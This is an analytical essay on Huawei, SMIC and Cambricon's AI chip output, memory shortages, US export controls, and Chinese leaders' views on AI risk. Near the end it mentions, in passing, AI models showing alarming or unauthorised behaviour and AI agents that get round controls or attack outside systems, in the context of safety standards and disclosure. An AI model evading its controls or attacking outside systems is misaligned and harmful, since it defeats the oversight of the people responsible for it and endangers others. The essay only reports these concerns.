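Huawei responded by designing a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't use HBM. It probably uses a relative of LPDDR, the memory found in phones, and reads 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. If a chip has to read 100 gigabytes of a model's weights to produce each token, the 950PR can produce at most 16 tokens a second and the 950DT 40. The difference matters less when processing a prompt, because the chip can process many tokens each time it reads the weights. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for processing prompts and keeps its HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answers.

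In September 2025, SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei would be unable to make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. It expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch AI's later figure. Its forecast for the total number of chips was too low. It had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for serving leading models on a large scale, but half of Huawei's estimated output now depends on similar memory. SemiAnalysis may still prove right about the usefulness of these chips, since a 950PR is a poor substitute for a chip with HBM when a model is generating text.

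CXMT had capacity for 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and the forecasts that Epoch AI uses have it reaching 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 two years later. Zhao Haijun gave a reason for caution about such plans on SMIC's February results call, according to a machine-made transcript that 業績會第一現場 published in *SMIC Q4 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast*. Speaking of the memory industry in general, he said that new factories can produce memory wafers fairly soon, but that HBM also has to be thinned, stacked and tested. Capacity and yields for those steps improve slowly, and customers take a long time to approve the result. New plants would therefore ease memory supply for phones and computers well before they eased it for AI.

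### What SMIC's leaders say

Zhao also said on that call that people want to build ten years' worth of data centres in one or two, and "haven't fully figured out what these data centers will be used for". He compared them to motorways and high-speed railways that have little traffic when they open. He was warning that some data centres might stand idle at first, but he did not forecast a collapse in demand. In the same answer he said that the shortage of memory for AI would probably last several years.

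By May he was more optimistic about SMIC's year. SMM's *SMIC Zhao Haijun* (2026) reports that the first reason he gave was AI demand for "supporting chips", the parts around an AI processor that supply its electricity and move its data. This demand had left SMIC short of capacity for power-management chips. According to Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Trans)* (2026), a condensed translation of the August call, SMIC's management said that a rack with 72 AI processors can need more than 16,000 power components. Management also said that new data centres "will not be idle", a clear change of tone from February.

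Zhao went further on 13 November, saying that demand for computing power still exceeds supply (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). He said the industry agrees that there will be a severe shortage of manufacturing capacity in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. The supply of AI memory may then roughly match demand, he said, but computing power and supporting chips may stay scarce. This is hard to reconcile, at least for the next two years, with the computing surplus that Ren forecast a year earlier. Zhao has an interest in telling investors that demand will last, but SMIC's factories are nearly full. 第一财经's *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续* (2026) puts their utilisation in the third quarter at 97.3%, up from 93.7%.

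That rise slowed SMIC's development work. The company had said in August that it tries to keep about 5% of its capacity for research and development, but in November Zhao said urgent orders had led it to slow its engineering and development wafers. He did not say which processes were affected. A foundry improves its yield by running such wafers and studying what went wrong, so staying at this level for long could delay better processes.

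Equipment is another constraint. In February Zhao said that SMIC had bought some key machines early but did not yet have all the supporting ones, so the machines that had arrived might not form complete production lines this year. He expected SMIC to add capacity for about 40,000 large wafers a month in 2026, after about 50,000 in 2025. In November he again said that delivery dates were uncertain, but that this year's expansion would go ahead as planned.

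SMIC's leaders say almost nothing about advanced nodes on these calls. When Zhao explained in February how analysts could work out capacity from spending, he used 28, 40 and 55 nm as examples, and nobody asked him about 7 nm. Older processes make up most of the business. SMIC's total capacity equals about 496,000 large wafers a month, so the 60,000 that SemiAnalysis forecast for advanced nodes would be about 12% of it.

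Asked in May which AI products SMIC supplies, management replied that it "does not make AI host processors", in Dolphin Research's translation. But SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that SMIC was making Ascend processors in volume, and Epoch AI bases its estimates for the 950 on the same view. The translation may have lost a qualification, or management may have been describing only the line of business it was asked about. SMIC also has good reason to avoid the subject, since US officials have warned that dealing in Ascend chips may break American law. The denial is weak evidence against the analysts, because no other Chinese foundry is known to make chips of this class in such numbers.

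The frankest statement from inside SMIC dates from December 2020, when Liang Mong-song offered to resign after the board chose Chiang Shang-yi, another former TSMC executive, as vice-chairman without consulting him. In his leaked resignation letter, Liang wrote that SMIC had finished developing its 7 nm technology and could begin trial production in April 2021. He wrote that work had also begun on the eight hardest technologies for 5 and 3 nm, but that full development would have to wait for EUV machines. Liang stayed, but SMIC never received the machines. It has since gone somewhat beyond 7 nm without them, but its density is still half that of TSMC's 3 nm-class process, so his view that full development of 5 and 3 nm required EUV has held up fairly well.

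### Cambricon's place in the queue

Chen Tianshi spoke in September 2025 of an unprecedented opportunity, and Cambricon's sales supported his claim. The company reported revenue of 4.6 billion yuan for the first nine months of that year, compared with 1.2 billion for all of 2024. It made a profit of 1.6 billion yuan after years of losses.

That growth started from sales to very few customers. In 2024 a single buyer accounted for about 79% of Cambricon's revenue, and the five largest for about 95%. SemiAnalysis reported that Cambricon's chips were especially popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Losing one such customer would seriously hurt Cambricon, and China's internet companies have alternatives. Alibaba and Baidu, for instance, design their own AI chips.

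Cambricon also has little choice of supplier. In a May 2026 investor analysis, Dolphin Research named it among SMIC's main customers for advanced nodes, alongside the chip designer Hygon and an "H company", which is evidently Huawei. SemiAnalysis expected the factories Huawei is building for itself to free some capacity at SMIC for other customers. If the wafer arithmetic above is roughly right, SMIC should have room for Cambricon's processors even without those factories, though low yields would make the processors expensive.

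Memory is the harder problem. Epoch AI assumes that in 2026 Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of the much smaller output of another Chinese maker, XMC, which together would be enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs. On the same assumptions, the rest of CXMT's HBM would be enough for only about 70,000 similar chips, and Cambricon would have to share it with Alibaba, Baidu and other designers. Some of these companies may still have foreign HBM, since Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of the 2024 stockpile went to companies other than Huawei. That fifth would be about 2.6 million stacks, enough for at most 325,000 chips with eight stacks each, but they have probably used much of it already.

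Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall to 65% by 2028 as Huawei's rivals grow. Because CXMT's output is also rising fast, Cambricon could then get far more memory than it does now. Until then, Cambricon's sales depend at least as much on how CXMT divides its HBM as on customer demand.

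## What the leaders say about export controls and AI's dangers

US export controls have cut Huawei off from its foundry in Taiwan and left China short of advanced machines and memory. Ren nevertheless says he is grateful to Donald Trump, the president who first imposed them on Huawei. *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) summarises an interview with Ren that The New York Times conducted in October 2026 and had published the day before, in late November. "Pass on our thanks to him," Ren told the reporters, and he asked them to mention the "Trump Corridor", a gilded hallway at Huawei's headquarters that executives have named after the president. He said the crackdown had turned Huawei into "a company of our own country", and he predicted that China will eventually overtake the United States in chips.

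### Thanks and complaints

Eric Xu had made a similar point a few months earlier. TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government* reported in June 2026 that he credited the restrictions with enabling China's "semiconductor industry chain to truly grow". Huawei's engineers had developed hundreds of chips under severe constraints, and the rest of the Chinese industry had worked with them. This effect is plausible, because Chinese suppliers had little chance of winning Huawei's business while it could buy the best foreign parts and tools. Once it could no longer buy them, Chinese suppliers got the orders, along with the money and practice they needed to improve.

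Ren sounded different when the restrictions were new. In a June 2019 discussion that Huawei (2019) published, he said the company had not expected such precise "strikes", each hitting its "vital parts". He compared Huawei to a Soviet warplane full of bullet holes and expected revenue to fall about $30 billion short of forecast. Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, told him during the discussion that this was Huawei's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred the United States into action. By January 2020 Ren was saying that the listing had had little impact because Huawei had spent hundreds of billions of yuan preparing for it, though Huawei did not lose TSMC until later that year.

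Ren was more downbeat again in November 2025, when he met the programming contestants. According to Huawei's minutes, *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025), he said, "We are doing everything on our own because we have no other choice." He said a company that relies only on itself cannot compete with companies that can draw on the whole world. He also mentioned a young Russian engineer at Huawei whose algorithm might speed up the arithmetic units in its chips. Huawei had not adopted it because a chip it had been designing for six or seven years was still not ready for production, and it could not simply switch to a new structure. Ren added that the United States had "pretty much only come after Huawei", which overlooks SMIC and Cambricon.

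Cambricon's filings list the controls as a risk. A listed company has to warn investors about threats to its business, so its filings leave less room for bravado than an interview does. The Chinese government also objects to the controls. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026) quotes commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian, who said on 4 June that the controls had "severely harmed" Chinese companies' interests and urged Washington to change course. Beijing would probably object in any case, but it would have less reason to ask for the controls' removal if it thought they helped Chinese companies.

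### Have the controls backfired?

Their best evidence is Nvidia's position in China. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, put Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at 66% in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now puts it at zero and says that US policy has "already largely backfired". Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April with support for Ascend, increased demand so much that the price of the 950PR reportedly rose by about 20%.

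The foundries are doing well too. SMIC's net profit rose nearly 262% in the second quarter, and profit at its smaller rival Hua Hong rose 386%, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). Both companies credited demand for AI. Some American analysts agree with Xu. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in October 2025 that the controls had helped Huawei and hurt American companies, as it notes in *Huawei Chairman Thanks US Sanctions for Fueling China’s Chip Breakthroughs* (2026).

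The controls were only part of the reason for Nvidia's fall to zero. In 2026 Washington licensed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a better chip than any it had allowed before, and Chinese companies placed orders, but by about May Nvidia had delivered none. The United States insisted that buyers use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, so buyers could not obey both. Beijing was also pressing companies to meet up to 80% of their needs from Chinese suppliers. Huawei has also had direct help from the state. China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026) puts Huawei's government grants at 7.3 billion yuan in 2023.

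Huang could reply that Beijing would not have risked turning Nvidia away if the controls had not first made Chinese buyers distrust American supply, and he would probably be partly right. In December 2025, when Beijing was refusing Nvidia's H20 chip, Chris McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that this was almost certainly a tactic to get permission for better chips. That was plausible at the time, but Beijing then had the chance to buy the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power, and still kept it out of data centres in China. A wish to protect Chinese chipmakers explains this better.

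Huawei's sales are also a poor measure of what China can manufacture. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Each 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs, and Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold only 907,000 by March 2026. Some of the dies went into the older 910B, but much of Huawei's growth in 2025 may still have come from chips with Taiwanese-made processors and Korean memory. If so, that growth resulted more from gaps in export-control enforcement than from the output of Chinese factories.

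McGuire mainly argues that Huawei is falling further behind. He found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, measured by total processing performance, the unit in the US export rules. From Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans, he calculated that the gap would grow to seventeen times in the second half of 2027. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, far more than most analysts expected, he calculated that its output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia would be making more chips and much faster ones.

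His central forecast for the number of chips now looks too low. It is half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 and two-thirds of its estimate for 2026. His high scenario was closer, and its 4% for 2026 nearly matches Epoch AI's figure.

Whether the controls have backfired therefore depends on what they were for. They have so far limited China's computing power. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. But the controls have failed to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, and money that once went to Nvidia now pays for Huawei's next designs.

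Export controls on chips bring Huawei customers, but it cannot serve them all because of the controls on chipmaking machines and memory. Xu admitted in September 2026 that Huawei could not make enough AI computing equipment for the Chinese market, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026). He is probably right that the controls helped Chinese suppliers grow, but production figures suggest that China has much less computing power than it would have had without the controls.

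Ren's prediction that China will overtake the United States is harder to test, because he gave no date. In 2025 he told the *People's Daily* that China would "never catch up with the U.S." without basic research, in Schneider's translation. He said Huawei spends about 60 billion yuan a year on basic research, a third of its research budget, and sets no targets for the scientists. He expected this research to take ten or twenty years, or longer, to produce results, so a wider gap in 2027 would not disprove his prediction, though there is little evidence for it yet.

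### Who gains from a weak or a strong Huawei

Ren has played down Chinese technology for years. At Davos in 2020 he called China "just a toddler" in supercomputing and other foundations of AI, and said the United States was worrying too much. In 2025 he said Huawei "isn't that formidable yet". Schneider points out that Huawei and the Chinese government have every incentive to talk like this. If American officials think Huawei and SMIC are weak, they may see less harm in relaxing the controls on chipmaking equipment and less need to spend money enforcing them.

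But Huawei also has chips to sell, and customers will not move their programs to Ascend if they think it has no future. That gives Ren a reason to say that clusters match the state of the art. His thanks to Trump may serve Huawei too, since Americans who believe that the controls only help China have a reason to drop them. His modesty and gratitude both support the case for looser controls, so neither is strong evidence of how well Huawei is doing. DeepSeek's published code and speed figures are better evidence because other engineers can check them.

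Nvidia benefits when Huawei looks strong, because if Huawei can supply China anyway, banning Nvidia's chips only reduces Nvidia's sales. China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Huang has called Huawei "the single most formidable technology company in China", according to China Money Network. In 2025 he said that competition from Huawei had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%, but Schneider noted that data to confirm this were hard to find. The argument that Huawei can supply China without Nvidia seems to have had some effect in Washington. McGuire says concern about Huawei as a rival was part of why the Trump administration decided to allow H200 sales.

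Nvidia's later claim to have lost the Chinese market is more credible. It says in its annual report that it is "effectively foreclosed" from selling data-centre computing there, and it leaves such sales out of its forecasts. Investors could sue over a false statement in that report. American makers of chipmaking machines have much the same interest as Nvidia in arguing that the controls create Chinese competitors. Politicians who want tighter controls can also point to a strong Huawei as a threat.

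People who defend the existing controls, such as McGuire, have the opposite incentive. He presents Huawei's weakness as proof that the controls work. The US Commerce Department estimated in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch AI's later figure for Huawei alone. Part of the difference may come from chips with TSMC dies, which the department may not have counted as made in China.

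### Ren on AI as a threat

Ren was already answering questions about AI's dangers in 2019. In June, he said that people should not regard AI as a "negative" technology, according to China Daily's *Huawei CEO holds dialogue with US tech experts* (2019). In September, he told two AI experts that AI would pose challenges for employment but that society could solve them, Ma (2019) reported in *Huawei founder opposes one world, two systems for AI*.

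He gave a fuller answer in January 2020, when he debated the historian Yuval Noah Harari at Davos. In the transcript, Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei and Yuval Noah Harari at Davos* (2020), Ren recalled that people feared the atomic bomb most when he was a child, yet nuclear technology later provided electricity and treated cancer. He saw "no need to panic about AI today", which he thought could do less harm than the bomb. Harari replied that the bomb had been easier to control because everyone could see that nobody would win a nuclear war. Many people think a country can win an AI race, he said, so each side does things it knows to be dangerous for fear that the other will do them first.

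Ren did not really answer this. He agreed that there should be rules on what researchers may study, but when the moderator asked about autonomous weapons, he said that he was no military expert and that if everyone could make weapons, they would be "just like sticks".

His optimism also depended on the kind of AI he had in mind. He said Huawei was studying only "weak AI", which works in a closed system with clear rules and complete information, such as a mine. Huawei now expects much less contained AI. Reuters reports that the company has forecast as many as 900 billion active AI agents by 2035, programs that plan tasks and use other software with little human supervision. Huawei lists agent security among the crucial technologies. Ren's 2020 argument does not cover such systems.

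### The last technological revolution

In his 2025 *People's Daily* interview, Ren said that AI might be "humanity's last technological revolution", with the possible exception of fusion power. He expected the revolution to take decades or centuries, and said there was no need to worry because China had many advantages, including its young people, power grid and communications network. He did not mean the phrase as a warning that machines will take over from human inventors, or from humans altogether. Guo Ping has since told new employees that Huawei works on the assumption that AI may be the last such revolution. According to *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026), Guo concluded that Huawei needs to gain a competitive advantage in AI.

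In November 2025 a university coach asked Ren how long it would take to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Ren gave no date. He said that the United States was exploring AGI and superintelligence, which would far surpass people, to settle questions such as what it means to be human. He said China was studying how to use AI in mines, hospitals, schools and cement works. In *Huawei’s founder makes subtle dig at lofty pursuits in AI*, Deng took this as criticism of the American approach.

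The contrast is too simple, because DeepSeek and the delivery company Meituan both build large general-purpose models. It also suits Huawei, which sells the networks and computers that mines and hospitals would need. Ren told the same audience that IT companies would contribute only 2% of the value AI creates and that the rest would come from its use in other industries.

Ren took unemployment more seriously than AI's other dangers. He said AI had already cut software engineers' workload by about 30% and might eventually cut it by 60–70%. If an automated factory makes 120 units in the time a staffed one makes 100, the country is richer, but somebody has to retrain the workers, and he suggested vouchers to pay for this. He also said China was holding back on automation because "slower advancement in this area is needed to ensure a stable social structure". He left AI's longer-term effects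 to sociologists, anthropologists and scientists, saying that Huawei looks three to five years ahead.

### Xu's case for speeding up

Eric Xu addressed the dangers of the most advanced models more directly on 17 September 2026. American developers had been reporting alarming behaviour by their models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development so that safeguards could catch up. Xu told reporters in Shanghai that Chinese developers might need to do the opposite. His argument runs roughly as follows:

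1. Some risks appear only in the strongest AI models.
2. Chinese developers lack the computing power to build models that strong, so they cannot yet perceive those risks.
3. They should therefore speed up until they can, while balancing development against risk.

Xu qualified almost every step of his argument with "maybe" or "may". Zilan Qian, an outside researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, agrees with much of the first half. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, quotes her as saying that AI is advancing faster in the United States and that people in American labs "may see more dangerous things" as a result. Her quoted remark does not mention computing power, but the figures for Huawei's and Nvidia's output support Xu's point about it. Those figures are harder to reconcile with Ren's advice to AI researchers in November 2025 that they need not worry about computing power.

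The claim that some risks appear only in the strongest models is plausible. Testing a model that cannot break into a well-defended computer system won't show what happens when one can. But many risks don't require a frontier model, including the risk to jobs that worries Ren. China is already drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, evidently without waiting until it has built the world's strongest model. According to Reuters, the standard's safeguards are meant to deal with agents that get round controls or attack outside systems.

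The conclusion also does not follow from the premises, because it assumes that developers must meet a danger in their own models before they can prepare for it. They can learn about it from other developers. In the same week as Xu's remarks, OpenAI said it would regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. A Chinese developer that is a year behind could read those reports and build safeguards before its own models can do the same things. If Xu is right that China is behind, it has extra time to prepare, and speeding up would shorten that time.

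Xu could answer that other companies' reports are not enough. He said that perhaps only the American developers know how advanced their models are, and they may leave anything embarrassing or commercially valuable out of their reports. Engineers also learn things by working with a model that they would miss in a written account, and they cannot fully test a safeguard without a model capable of defeating it. These are good reasons to give Chinese safety researchers controlled access to stronger models and enough computing power to study them. They do less to justify speeding up a whole industry, because a company racing to catch up may put a dangerous model into use before its researchers understand it.

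Xu's call for balance could in principle address this, but he did not say how much risk is too much or when a developer should stop. His advice would also be good for Huawei's business. Chinese developers need more computing power to build stronger models, and Huawei is their main domestic supplier, though it currently has none to spare.
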